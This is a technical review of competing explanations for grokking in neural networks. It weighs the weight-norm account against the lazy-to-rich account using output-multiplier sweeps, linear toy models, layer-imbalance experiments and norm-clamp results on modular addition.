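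In the polynomial model, the squared norm per hidden unit, Tr M, starts at D, and the perfect solution requires it to be |β|²/(aε). If D = |β|² = 100 and ε = 0.25, the norm has to rise from 100 to 400 when a = 1, and fall from 100 to 40 when a = 10. The same task can therefore require a rising or a falling norm, depending on the experimenter's choice of a.

If the experimenter subtracts the initial output, the perfect solution needs an extra 100 (the starting value), so the norm rises in both cases, to 500 when a = 1 and 140 when a = 10. Some of the increase comes from how the experimenter defined the output.

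With 50 training examples, we can build a memorizing solution to compare with these by starting from hidden weight vectors that average to zero and adding the same vector v to each. After subtracting the initial output, we get a network output of a[v·x + (ε/2)(v·x)²]. Fitting the examples places 50 conditions on the 100 coordinates of v, so a solution exists, and its typical size follows from the Gaussian distribution of the inputs. Without the subtraction, setting every hidden weight vector equal to v gives the same function.

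| Mean squared norm per hidden unit | a = 1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect solution, initial output kept | 400 | 40 |
| Memorizing solution, initial output kept | about 50 | about 0.7 |
| Perfect solution, initial output subtracted | 500 | 140 |
| Memorizing solution, initial output subtracted | about 150 | about 101 |

The memorizing solution needs less norm in every case, which agrees with the idea of Varma and colleagues that memorizing needs less norm than generalizing when the training set is small. The memorizing solution also generalizes badly. At a = 1, its average squared error on new inputs is about 1.2, compared with 0.75 for a network that always outputs zero.

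When there are more examples than coordinates, shifting every unit by the same vector generally can't fit the data, but a more general argument still applies. Averaged over new inputs, the linear part of the output is zero and the quadratic part depends only on Tr M. Any network whose average output is correct therefore has the same norm as the perfect solution, even if its weights point in useless directions. A memorizing network has a larger norm than the perfect solution only if its outputs on new inputs are too large on average. So in this setting there is no general reason for the generalizing solution to have a smaller norm than a memorizing one.

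So Kumar and colleagues' conclusion holds in this model, although the comparison with the starting weights doesn't establish it. The conclusion depends on fixing the output weights at 1. If training can make output weights positive or negative, a memorizing network may use large contributions that cancel on average but still increase the norm. A generalizing solution could then have a smaller norm than the memorizing one.

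The case where the norm falls (a = 10 with the initial output kept) also provides little support for the weight-norm account. The initial output is too large, and the network can correct this by reducing Tr M. Under the initial NTK, it learns this overall size about 50 times faster than the other quadratic functions, which include the direction of β. Most of the fall in norm should therefore happen well before the network generalizes.

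### The versions that fail and the version that survives

Several networks grokked without weight decay, so grokking does not require it. Nor does the norm have to fall during grokking. In the polynomial task, the norm rose while the features came to match the target, so a falling norm and the departure from lazy training are not the same change.

The claim that a network groks only if it starts above its critical norm is also seriously in doubt, but the evidence is less direct. Gromov's formula gives one generalizing solution a norm well above the starting norm, and in Gning and Dohmatob's model the delay is longer when the weights start smaller. Refuting the claim directly would require measuring a grokking network's test loss at a range of fixed norms, to locate the critical norm independently of the run.

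A narrower version of the weight-norm explanation still holds. When several solutions fit the data equally well and the generalizing one needs less norm for the same outputs or margin, pressure towards small weights can lead training to that solution, though this can take a long time if the pressure is weak. A rising raw norm doesn't contradict this claim, especially under cross-entropy. But the claim applies only to tasks and networks where the generalizing solution needs less norm, and it doesn't explain every case of grokking.

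## Changing laziness while the starting norm stays fixed

A network whose norm rises as it groks counts against one version of the weight-norm account, but it doesn't show that laziness matters instead. A more direct test is to keep the initial weights fixed and change how lazy the network is, for example by multiplying its output by a constant. If large weights delay generalization only because they make a network lazy, as Kumar and colleagues claim, changing this multiplier should lengthen or remove the delay just as changing the weights does, whereas it should have no effect on the delay if only the raw starting norm matters.

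### Sweeps of the output multiplier

Kumar and colleagues varied the multiplier a in three networks that other researchers had already shown to grok. On MNIST, they lowered a while keeping the enlarged initial weights that Liu and colleagues had introduced. The delay shrank continuously and disappeared at a = 0.0001. On modular addition, they used a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied in 2023. At a = 0.15, its test curve nearly coincided with its training curve, and larger multipliers made the delay more pronounced. In the teacher-student task, where Liu and colleagues had produced a delay by doubling the student's weights, lowering a removed the delay and raising a lengthened it.

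They found the same pattern in their own two-layer network for modular addition, which they trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. So the raw starting norm doesn't determine whether a network groks.

The teacher-student sweep is weaker evidence than it looks. The task's targets are numbers, and Kumar and colleagues counted an output as correct if it came within 0.001 of the teacher's. In an appendix, they plot the accuracy of a single run at several tolerances, and the delay appears at some but not others. The training and test losses fall together throughout, and they call the apparent grokking a "mirage". A multiplier that changes this delay may only be changing when the error falls below an arbitrary tolerance.

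Chou and colleagues raise a different doubt about MNIST. They find that the network's internal representation gets worse in the early epochs, and they attribute the apparent delay to the unusual training set-up. If they are right, the MNIST sweep shows how to remove a problem that the large weights caused, and it may provide little evidence about grokking on arithmetic.

### Why most of the sweeps fit both accounts

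In a homogeneous network, multiplying the output by a constant is equivalent to rescaling all the weights, so it changes the critical norm even though the starting norm stays fixed. The three-layer MNIST network is close to homogeneous. If we ignore any bias terms, it has degree 3, so an output multiplier of 0.0001 has the same effect on its output as multiplying every weight by 0.0001^(1/3), or about 0.046. If its initial weights were nine times the standard size, as in Liu and colleagues' main run, it would start from the same function as a network with no multiplier and weights about 0.42 times the standard size (9 × 0.046). The weight-norm account predicts no delay for such a network.

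Kumar and colleagues also varied both the initialization scale c and the multiplier a in a two-layer network learning their polynomial task. They measured the relative weight change, ‖w − w₀‖/‖w₀‖, and the final test loss. Both were approximately functions of ac² alone. A network with c = 2 and a = 1 should therefore behave much like one with c = 1 and a = 4, although its starting norm is twice as large.

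This is good evidence that the starting norm is only part of what matters, but it doesn't favour laziness over a critical norm that depends on the multiplier. In a homogeneous two-layer network, the critical norm falls as 1/√a, so the ratio of starting norm to critical norm is proportional to c√a, the square root of ac². So ranking networks by laziness or by excess norm gives the same order. Chou and colleagues also note that scaling the output is mathematically equivalent to enlarging the initial weights.

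This objection applies only partly to the teacher-student network, because its tanh units make it non-homogeneous. Multiplying its output by a is the same as multiplying only its final-layer weights by a, which changes the direction of the weight vector as well as its length. However, this is also the task in which the losses show no delay.

The runs without weight decay are more useful. The polynomial task and the two-layer modular addition network had no decay to push the norm down towards a critical value, yet a larger multiplier still lengthened the delay. The learning-rate correction is also appropriate there, since both used squared error and plain gradient descent. It would help to know how the norm changed at each value of a, because when a is large, a perfect solution in the polynomial model can require a smaller norm than that of the starting weights. Even so, the weight-norm account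 has no formula for the delay in these runs, while the lazy-to-rich account predicts whether the delay should grow or shrink.

### Trading weight decay against laziness

In their compensation experiment with the transformer, Kumar and colleagues removed the delay with stronger weight decay and brought it back with a larger multiplier. They expected this result if weight decay and the multiplier have opposite effects on feature learning.

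A simpler reading is possible if they also applied their usual learning-rate correction, because dividing η by a² divides the decay per step, ηλ, as well. Writing η₀ for the learning rate at a = 1, the three runs would have had these settings:

| a | λ | Learning rate | Decay per step | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4η₀ | 4η₀ | Late |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4η₀ | 20η₀ | No visible delay |
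| 1.4 | 5 | 0.51η₀ | 2.6η₀ | Late |

Raising the multiplier would have cut the learning rate almost eightfold. The decay per step would then have been lower than in the first run, despite the larger λ, and the delay would have returned because the weights were shrinking slowly again.

Such a delay wouldn't require feature learning. Pracher and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Xu and colleagues that ridge regression, a linear method with fixed features, can grok when trained by gradient descent with weight decay. The proof bounds the delay in terms of the learning rate, weight decay, amount of data, number of features and initialization.

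The transformer may also not have been very lazy to begin with. When Kumar and colleagues compared it with its linear approximation, the two losses soon separated, which they attribute to weight decay. They conclude that a lazy-to-rich transition is a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism for delayed feature learning.

### The learning-rate correction under AdamW

Singh and colleagues examined the correction itself. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, using cross-entropy loss and AdamW with η₀ = 0.001 and λ = 1. Each run lasted 10,000 full-batch epochs.

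They trace how the multiplier a affects one weight update. With squared error, the gradient grows roughly as a², because a multiplies both the slope of the output and the output that is compared with the target. With plain gradient descent, dividing η by a² cancels this growth. With cross-entropy, the error is a predicted probability minus 0 or 1, so it can't grow in proportion to a, and the gradient grows only roughly as a. AdamW's rescaling of the gradient removes that factor of a. At least early in training, the update is about the same size whatever the value of a.

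Dividing η by a² in this setting therefore corrects for an effect that AdamW has already removed. It makes both the steps and the decay four times as large at a = 0.5 and a quarter as large at a = 2. Singh and colleagues confirmed that raising either the learning rate or λ alone makes this transformer generalize sooner.

They then ran the multiplier sweep with two settings of η. With η = η₀/a², larger multipliers delayed generalization, as Kumar and colleagues had found, but with η held at 0.001, larger multipliers made the network generalize sooner.

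The reversal is hard to explain under either account. A larger multiplier should make the network lazier and lower its critical norm, so both accounts would suggest a longer delay.

Singh and colleagues explain the result using the softmax, the function that turns the network's scores into probabilities. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.73. Doubling both scores raises it to 0.88. Raising the multiplier sharpens the probabilities just as lowering the softmax temperature does, and earlier work had found that temperature affects how well networks generalize.

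Their constant-rate sweep isn't a clean test of laziness either. They treat a comparison as fair if the weight updates are of similar size at every a, but a lazier network's weights are supposed to move less, and the original correction was meant to make the outputs change at the same speed. Under AdamW, a weight update of size η changes the output by about aη, so matching output speeds would require η = η₀/a. At a = 2, the output moves twice as fast as at a = 1 with a constant learning rate, and half as fast with the a² correction. A better sweep would use η₀/a and multiply λ by a to keep the decay per step the same.

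Their criticism still rules out the transformer sweep and the compensation experiment as evidence for laziness, because an effect can't be credited to the multiplier alone if its direction depends on the learning rate. The criticism doesn't apply to the two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent on squared error.

### Do the features stand still before grokking?

Singh and colleagues also checked whether their transformer was ever lazy. They recorded its features at the last point before the final layer, using only training examples, and formed a matrix Z from the products of these features with one another. Two measures summarize the eigenvalues of Z. The effective rank counts roughly how many directions the features use. If pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, it equals

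exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

which is 10 for ten equal eigenvalues and close to 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates. The other measure is the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues, where a low exponent means a heavy tail of large ones.

Both measures changed throughout training, including after the network had fitted its training data but before it generalized. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network was learning features all along. Their measures are related to the NTK, because the final layer's contribution to the NTK consists of the inner products between these same features and has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Z. The effective rank ignores the overall size of the eigenvalues, so a change in it means that this part of the NTK has changed by more than a rescaling.

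The early changes in effective rank are hard to reconcile with a strictly lazy first phase in this network. They may or may not have helped with modular addition, because effective rank doesn't measure usefulness for the task. The paper limits its conclusion to transformers learning modular addition with adaptive optimizers and says that it may not carry over to other settings, although a three-layer version showed similar grokking behaviour.

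In another experiment, they changed the delay without changing the multiplier or the initial weight matrices by inserting layer normalization, which rescales a layer's inputs to a standard size, at different places in the transformer. The network generalized fastest when they normalized the inputs to the feed-forward block, the part of the transformer that follows attention. When they normalized only the inputs to attention's queries and keys, which determine how much each symbol attends to the others, the network did not generalize within 10,000 epochs.

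Singh and colleagues think that the feed-forward block can memorize by relying on the size of its inputs. In a network without normalization, they measured the training loss with only the direction of those inputs kept. This loss was high while the network was memorizing and fell as it grokked. The scale of the *activations* matters here, and neither the total weight norm nor a general measure of laziness would show where in the network it matters.

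### Changing the balance between layers

Changing the balance between layers can change laziness without a multiplier. In a two-layer network, the gradient for each layer is proportional to the size of the weights in the other. Nam and colleagues explain that when one layer has much larger weights, it receives almost no gradient and stays nearly fixed while the other layer learns.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, in *Get rich quick*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 50 hidden units to imitate a teacher with three. Let p be a hidden unit's incoming weight vector and q its outgoing weight. The imbalance is

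δ = q² − ‖p‖²

and gradient flow without weight decay keeps it constant. Two of their runs started from the same random directions, one with δ = 1 and the other with δ = −1. By their formulas, the first had q ≈ ±1 and ‖p‖ ≈ 0.01 in every unit, and the second had these sizes exchanged. The total norm was therefore identical, about 7.1. The initial function was identical too, since it depends only on the product of q and p.

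The hidden units turned to line up with the teacher's in the network with δ = 1, but showed no such alignment in the one with δ = −1. In a larger version of the experiment, with 100 inputs, 1,000 examples and 16 random seeds, networks with small initial outputs and negative δ trained lazily, while those with positive δ reached the lowest test loss.

This comparison separates norm from laziness more cleanly than any multiplier sweep. Both networks have the same architecture, starting norm, initial function and output scale, so no change of units turns one into a larger copy of the other. However, neither run tests for grokking, where a network fits its data early and generalizes late.

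In the linear model that Kunin and colleagues solve exactly, which has one hidden unit, a large negative δ delays feature learning at nearly constant norm. The outgoing weight q adjusts quickly, and the incoming weights p then turn towards the target at a rate proportional to 1/|δ|. The squared norm is

q² + ‖p‖² = √(δ² + 4q²‖p‖²)

If δ = −10 and fitting the target requires q‖p‖ to grow from nearly 0 to 1, the squared norm rises from 10 to 10.2 (2%), while p may have to turn through a large angle. This is not quite grokking, because the training error also stays high until p has turned.

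They tested grokking in a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic. They divided the initial embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols, by a factor between 0.1 and 10, and separately varied the output multiplier from 0.5 to 1.5. For each combination, they ran five random seeds for up to 30,000 steps and recorded when test accuracy reached 99%. The model generalized much earlier with smaller embeddings, and earliest when the multiplier was also small.

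Kunin and colleagues attribute the speed-up to faster learning in the early layers. But they rescaled only the embeddings and did not hold the total norm fixed, so every network that grokked sooner also started with a smaller norm. The embeddings make up less than 6% of the parameters, and if all the weights had the same variance, dividing the embeddings by 10 would lower the total norm by only about 3%. The reduction could be much larger in practice, because PyTorch, the software library they used, by default gives embedding entries a far larger variance than other weights. With that default, the embeddings would hold most of the norm. The multiplier half of the experiment used the a² correction, so if they trained with AdamW, it has the problem that Singh and colleagues identified.

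The norm can easily explain the embedding result too. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) shows that, under weight decay, an embedding takes at least ln(C/ε)/λ to come within ε of its final value, where C grows with the embedding's initial size. This is Liu and colleagues' delay formula, in different symbols, applied to a single layer. In the paper's experiments, small initial embeddings sped up convergence and frozen embeddings slowed it. The slowdown suggests that the embeddings have to change during training, but the speedup is as consistent with a smaller norm as with a better balance.

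The equal-norm pair of ReLU networks could be turned into a grokking test. The test would train both networks with the same weight decay, on a task and training set where the lazier one fits early and generalizes late, and compare their delays between fitting and generalizing. The weight-norm formula predicts equal delays, since both networks have the same starting norm and critical norm. The lazy-to-rich account predicts a longer delay for the lazier network.

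Weight decay would also reduce the imbalance. In a two-layer ReLU network under gradient flow, it makes δ shrink as e^(−2λt), because the loss gradient leaves δ unchanged and decay shrinks both of its terms at the same rate. A network that starts lazy because of imbalance would therefore tend to become balanced, and so leave the lazy regime, after a time proportional to 1/λ. Its delay could then scale as 1/λ, like a delay caused by large weights, even if its starting norm were no larger than that of a network that generalized at once.

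## Grokking without a change from lazy to rich

A model that is linear in its weights has the same NTK throughout training, so it can never leave the lazy regime. If such a model fits its training data early and generalizes late, something other than feature learning must have caused the late generalization.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the correct weights are (1, 0), so the second input is irrelevant. It trains on one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1, from starting weights (0, 10) and with λ = 0.001. Because the second input is zero in this example, the training loss has no effect on w₂. Under gradient flow on half the squared error,

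w₁(t) ≈ 1 − e^(−t) and w₂(t) = 10e^(−λt)

The squared training error is about e^(−2t), which falls below 0.01 at time 2.3. For new inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is (w₁ − 1)² + w₂². This error falls below 0.01 only when decay has reduced w₂ to 0.1, at time ln(100)/λ, or about 4,600.

| Time | w₂ | Norm | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
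| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 101 |
| 2.3 | 9.98 | 10.02 | 0.01 | 99.6 |
| 2,300 | 1 | 1.41 | Near 0 | 1 |
| 4,600 | 0.1 | 1.00 | Near 0 | 0.01 |

The weight-norm account describes this model well. At a fixed norm R above 1, training sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂² = R² − 1, so the training error is zero and the test error is R² − 1. When R is below 1, the model can't reach its target, and both errors are (1 − R)². The reduced training loss is L-shaped, and the reduced test loss is U-shaped with its minimum at a critical norm of 1. Without weight decay, w₂ would stay at 10. The kernel is always x · x′, so laziness doesn't explain any of this behavior.

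The delay formula works less well. It predicts a delay of ln(10/1)/λ, or about 2,300, but the test error at that time is still 1, no better than always predicting zero. The predicted delay is too short because the total norm includes the useful weight w₁, so the norm levels off near 1 while w₂ still has to shrink.

A defender of the lazy-to-rich account could object that the delay comes from the model's initial output, 10x₂, and that Kumar and colleagues subtract the initial output in their experiments. With that subtraction, the model predicts w₁x₁ + (w₂ − 10)x₂ and generalizes as soon as it fits the data. Decay then shrinks w₂ to zero, which adds −10x₂ to the prediction and raises the test error to 100. In both versions, decay causes the late change, but the change improves generalization only if the small-weight solution is correct.

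### The weight-decay clock

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) analyses all models that are linear in their weights and trained on squared error with momentum, where each step adds a fraction μ of the previous one. Some directions in weight space change the training predictions, and the weights settle quickly along them. Other directions, such as w₂, change predictions on new inputs but not on training inputs, and Kim calls these the grokking subspace. The remaining directions affect no predictions.

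Only weight decay acts on the grokking subspace. The component of the weights in that subspace shrinks by a factor of e about every

(1 − μ)/(ηλ) steps

when decay is weak, and it never shrinks if λ = 0. This rate applies when decay is part of the gradient, so that momentum accumulates it. If the optimizer instead applies decay separately from momentum, the shrinkage takes 1/(1 − μ) times as long, or ten times as long at μ = 0.9.

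Kim checked the theory on a model with 60 weights, 20-dimensional inputs and eight training examples. Of the 60 directions in weight space, eight affected the training predictions, 12 formed the grokking subspace and 40 had no effect on any prediction. About two-thirds of the squared starting norm was thus irrelevant to generalization. In one experiment, Kim waited until the model had fitted its data, then multiplied only the grokking component by factors from 0.03 to 30. The training predictions did not change, but the time that component took to fade changed in proportion to the logarithm of the factor, with a tenfold increase adding about 1,100 steps. Kim presents these runs as checks of the mathematics, not as evidence about deep networks.

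To test the prediction on a real grokking task, Kim trained a two-layer network with quadratic units on addition modulo 17, starting from five times the standard weight scale. The network fitted its 158 training pairs by about step 400 and passed 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500. Kim then tried 27 combinations of learning rate η, weight decay λ and momentum μ, and plotted the time to 90% test accuracy against (1 − μ)/(ηλ) on logarithmic axes for the runs that reached it. The fitted slope was 1.01, where exact proportionality would give 1. The test loss also approached its final value at a rate within 25% of the predicted one.

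The agreement is good, but every run used the same random seed, architecture and training set. The agreement also doesn't show that the linear mechanism was responsible, because networks that learn features can follow the same rule. Kim does not claim to explain grokking that occurs without weight decay, or the sharp jump in test accuracy.

### A delay that neither account explains

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) found a delay in generalization in a linear model even without weight decay. A linear student is trained to match a linear teacher on n examples, each with d random Gaussian inputs. The student's starting weights and the teacher's weights are drawn at random with the same typical size, so the student's weight norm doesn't need to shrink for it to match the teacher.

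The delay arises because some combinations of inputs happen to vary little in the training set. An error along such a combination adds little to the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly, but it adds as much to the test loss as any other error. The size of the effect depends on ρ = d/n, the ratio of inputs to examples. (Levi and colleagues write λ for this ratio, which is not weight decay.) When ρ is below 1, the test loss late in training is about 1/(1 − √ρ)² times the training loss, and both fall at the same exponential rate. The delay in steps is therefore about

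ln(1/(1 − √ρ)) / (2η(1 − √ρ)²)

in the limit of a very strict tolerance for error. At η = 0.01, it is about 40 steps with ten examples per input (ρ = 0.1) and about 56,000 steps with only slightly more examples than inputs (ρ = 0.9). At looser tolerances the delay is shorter.

If there are fewer examples than inputs, some combinations of inputs never appear in the training data, as in the two-weight example. Training without weight decay then leaves a fraction 1 − 1/ρ of the initial test loss. Weight decay can remove the student's random weights along those combinations but can't recover the teacher's weights, so it only halves the remaining error. The two-weight model, by contrast, generalizes fully because the correct value of its unused weight is zero.

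The scale of the student's initial weights matters little in this model. Multiplying them by c multiplies both losses by (1 + c²)/2, or 2.5 when c = 2, which has the same effect as a stricter tolerance. This delay can therefore occur without an excess weight norm or a change in the kernel.

Levi and colleagues also call grokking in their regression setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". They follow Liu and colleagues in counting an output as correct when its squared error is below a threshold ε. Accuracy is then an explicit function of the loss, and it reaches about 95% when the loss falls to ε/4. Training loss reaches that level before test loss does, but neither curve changes its behaviour there.

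The criticism applies to the sudden jump more than to the delay. In the two-weight example, loosening the threshold from 0.01 to 1 would move the apparent time of generalization from 4,600 to 2,300. But at time 10, the training error is already about one part in a million while the test error is 98, and that gap doesn't depend on the threshold. Modular addition also has discrete answers, so its accuracy doesn't depend on an arbitrary tolerance.

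Other linear models show similar delays. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in a linear classifier and in Gaussian processes, and finds that adding irrelevant input dimensions can widen the gap between training and test performance. This fits Levi and colleagues' analysis, since extra inputs raise ρ. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) solves a model that groks without regularization, and Kim attributes its delay to nearly flat directions that slow training near the point where the data become linearly separable. The ridge regression proof mentioned earlier, from *To Grok Grokking* (2026), covers a case with weight decay.

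So late generalization does not always require new features, but it does when a network learns modular addition from little enough data. *Why Do You Grok?* proves that a fixed kernel that treats all the symbols alike needs at least some constant fraction of the addition table to generalize, however large the table is. A network that learns the rule from less data than that must change its features at some point, but those features need not have been nearly fixed beforehand.

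### Networks that leave the lazy regime early

To test whether a network starts lazy, one can train a linearized copy alongside it. The copy uses the gradients ∇f(w₀, x) as fixed features, and its loss stays close to the network's as long as training is lazy. When Kumar and colleagues did this for the teacher-student task, the two losses stayed close until they had halved. For their transformer learning modular addition, the two losses soon separated, but the transformer still grokked.

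Kumar and colleagues attribute the early separation to weight decay, which could cause it without any feature learning, because shrinking all the weights of a homogeneous network rescales its kernel. But they also point out that the separation coincided with a large early rise in weight norm, which decay can't produce. If the norm rises by half, the weights must have moved a distance of at least half their initial norm, much further than a lazy network's weights should move. The loss curves don't show whether this movement changed the pattern of the kernel or only its size. Singh and colleagues found that the effective rank of the features changed throughout training in a similar transformer, which suggests that the pattern changed here too.

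Grokking therefore does not always require a lazy start, which is one of Kumar and colleagues' three conditions for it. This is why they call the lazy-to-rich transition sufficient but not necessary. A weaker claim can still be true, namely that the network fits its training data before features useful for the task become effective.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, provide evidence about when those features form. They trained the same kind of transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and worked out how it adds after grokking. It represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies, combines them to represent the sum as a rotation, and gives the highest score to the answer that matches this rotation. Removing the five frequencies their main network used reduced its performance to chance, whereas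 removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues then looked for this mechanism earlier in training by measuring two modified losses. The restricted loss is computed with only the five key frequencies, so it falls when the general mechanism improves. The excluded loss is computed without those frequencies, so on training examples it shows how well the network does by memorization alone. Both losses changed smoothly before test accuracy rose. They divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The network builds the general mechanism during circuit formation. Test accuracy jumps later, during cleanup, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorizing mechanism.

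In this network, feature learning takes up much of the delay, but the delay continues until weight decay has weakened the memorizing components, which still dominate the output on new inputs. The lazy-to-rich account describes the slow development of features, and the weight-norm account describes the removal of memorization. Neither process requires the features to be fixed at the start.

### Modular arithmetic at ordinary norms

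The transformer also started from ordinary weights. The simplest weight-norm account predicts no delay in that case, because standard initializations usually give a norm no larger than the critical one. The lazy-to-rich account also predicts no delay if ordinary weights put the network in the rich regime, but in wide networks they may not. *Why Do You Grok?* notes that heavily overparameterized networks with typical initializations behave like kernel methods early in training, and that even very weak regularization eventually moves them away from this behavior. The lazy-to-rich account can therefore explain grokking at ordinary norms in sufficiently wide networks, but it probably doesn't explain the transformer's grokking, because the transformer departed from its linearization early.

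Liu and colleagues answer that the critical norm falls as the representation improves, so a norm that suits random embeddings is too large once they become orderly. They estimate the resulting delay in their small addition model by plotting the log of the decoder's norm against how disordered the representation is.

After the model fits its data, decay reduces the logarithm of the norm at a constant speed ηλ until the model reaches the boundary where the training loss starts to rise. The norm and the representation then change together along this boundary. If the layers share a learning rate, the whole trip takes

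(ℓ + h tan ψ) / (ηλ) steps

where ℓ is the total fall in the logarithm of the norm, h the improvement needed in the representation, and ψ the angle between the boundary and the norm axis. The first term is the original delay formula. The second is the extra time the model needs because its representation has to improve. With 55 training examples the boundary was less steep than with 45, so the predicted delay was shorter. With 35 or fewer, the boundary did not lead to the generalizing solution.

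The starting norm also understates how far the norm has to fall, because memorization can raise the norm first, as it did in Liu and colleagues' transformer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports a similar rise and fall in a network learning a group operation, a generalization of modular addition. The sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorization, around epoch 2,000. It fell during circuit formation, which lasted until about epoch 87,000, then dropped sharply during cleanup, when the test loss finally fell.

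If a network has a critical norm of 25 and its norm starts at 30 and rises to 60, the delay formula gives 0.18/λ from the starting norm and 0.88/λ from the peak. A norm that starts only slightly above the critical value can therefore rise well above it during training, which lengthens the predicted delay.

But the overshoot is too small to explain the full delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of e every 1,000 steps. The network fitted its training data early but generalized only after around 10,000 steps. Over that time, decay alone would shrink the norm about 22,000-fold, and a tenfold fall would take only 2,300 steps, so something must have opposed decay for most of the delay. The boundary in Liu and colleagues' model is a plausible explanation, since the loss gradient there holds the norm up while the representation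 improves. If so, the weight-norm account no longer needs a large starting norm, but it depends on slow feature learning for most of the delay.

The overshoot may not occur in every network. *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained with Adam on permutations and modular arithmetic. In its description, the initial weights lie on a thin outer shell, the memorizing solutions on a shell inside it, and the generalizing solutions in a compact core. A network moving inward through these regions would lose norm while memorizing and again while generalizing.

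Grokking from small initial norms is even harder to reconcile with the critical-norm explanation. Gromov's network probably started below the norm of its generalizing solution, and in Gning and Dohmatob's model, smaller weights lengthened the delay. Allowing the critical norm to fall as the representation improves does not explain these cases, because the weight norm rises as the model generalizes.

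### Whether a network becomes lazy during training

An early departure from the linearization could still fit the lazy-to-rich account if the network became lazy later. The network would then change its features while memorizing, use nearly fixed features for a long time, and change them again before generalizing. The norm overshoot makes this possible in principle, since doubling every weight in a homogeneous network of degree 2 quadruples the laziness measure a c^L/s.

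Networks also become lazy in a less interesting sense, by fitting their training data. If we evaluate Chizat and colleagues' κ at the current weights instead of the initial ones, its first factor is the remaining training error, which approaches zero as the network fits the data. Removing the rest of the error then requires almost no change in features, so any smooth network passes the test for laziness unless its slopes vanish too. But weight decay can keep moving the weights after the training error is gone, so to show that the network is lazy during the delay, we have to show that its kernel keeps the same pattern while decay acts.

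The available measurements mostly show networks changing internally before they generalize. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss fell while the ordinary training and test losses were flat, so useful features were already developing. In their review of NTK measurements, Pracher and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the kernel changed substantially before test performance improved. Changes in the geometry of the network's representations coincided more closely with generalization than changes in the kernel did. The review also cites Lin (2025), who found that the kernel's leading directions align with periodic features in trained networks, and that this alignment changes during grokking. A network can therefore leave the lazy regime well before it generalizes, so when it leaves is a poor predictor of when it will generalize.

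Kim's modular addition network provides a more direct test of laziness after fitting. At step 2,000, when the network had fitted its data but not yet generalized, Kim computed the slopes of its outputs with respect to all 6,528 weights and used them to find the weight directions that affected the outputs on 120 unseen pairs but not on the training data. If the slopes had stayed fixed, the component of the weights along those directions should have shrunk by a factor of e about every 1,700 steps. It shrank several times more slowly, and Kim takes this as a sign that the slopes rotated substantially during grokking. The fixed-slope approximation made at step 2,000 therefore failed before the delay was over, even though the network had started from enlarged weights, which should have favoured laziness.

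## Holding the norm fixed during training

Kim's measurements show that one network's slopes changed during its delay, but not what ended the delay. Truong and colleagues found that the norm of a small network learning modular addition peaked near step 340, while the network was memorizing, and then fell. As the norm fell, periodic patterns in the embeddings grew stronger and the network generalized. Either the falling norm or the changing features could have caused the generalization.

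To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can rescale the weights throughout training to keep their norm at a chosen value, as Liu and colleagues did to obtain their U-shaped curve. This procedure, called a norm clamp, also cancels almost all of the effect of weight decay, because decay multiplies the weights by a common factor and the rescaling reverses it. Any later improvement must therefore come from the gradient of the training loss.

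### A small fixed norm

Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 while holding its weight norm at 0.8 times the usual initial value. Training and test accuracy rose together, and the delay almost disappeared. In ordinary runs, this transformer's norm rises early and falls later, and the constraint removed both changes.

This experiment shows that keeping the norm low can prevent most of the delay, but not why, because a smaller norm generally also makes a network less lazy. It also doesn't show what happens when a network is kept above the norm at which it would normally generalize.

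### Holding networks above and below their usual norm

Truong and colleagues ran that experiment on a network with an embedding for each number, one hidden layer of 256 units and an output layer. It learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the table. With λ = 1 and no clamp, it grokked at a norm of about 54.6. They let each network memorize its training data, then clamped its norm at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 or 1.30 times that norm. They repeated this at four learning rates, with 16 random seeds per setting and a limit of 30,000 steps. Runs with the same seed started from the same weights and used the same training examples.

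The networks grokked at every held norm. These are the median steps at which test accuracy reached 90%:

| Held norm | Relative to free runs | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

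At two of the learning rates, a few networks with the highest norm had not grokked by the step limit, so those medians are slightly too low. At η = 0.001, no network with this norm grokked before step 20,000. The group had previously stopped training at that step and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. When they repeated the setting with a limit of 160,000 steps, all 12 networks grokked within 47,000 steps.

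A finer sweep gave the relation

T ∝ e^(7.6ρ)

where T is the time to grok and ρ the held norm divided by the norm at which free runs grok. Raising ρ by 0.1 therefore roughly doubles the time. The relation held from ρ = 0.85 to 1.25, but at 1.30 the networks grokked about 30% sooner than it predicts. Truong and colleagues found similar exponents, between 7.1 and 7.9, for four moduli from 41 to 71. With modulus 31, networks clamped at ρ = 0.85 memorized but did not grok within the limit, so a norm can also be too low.

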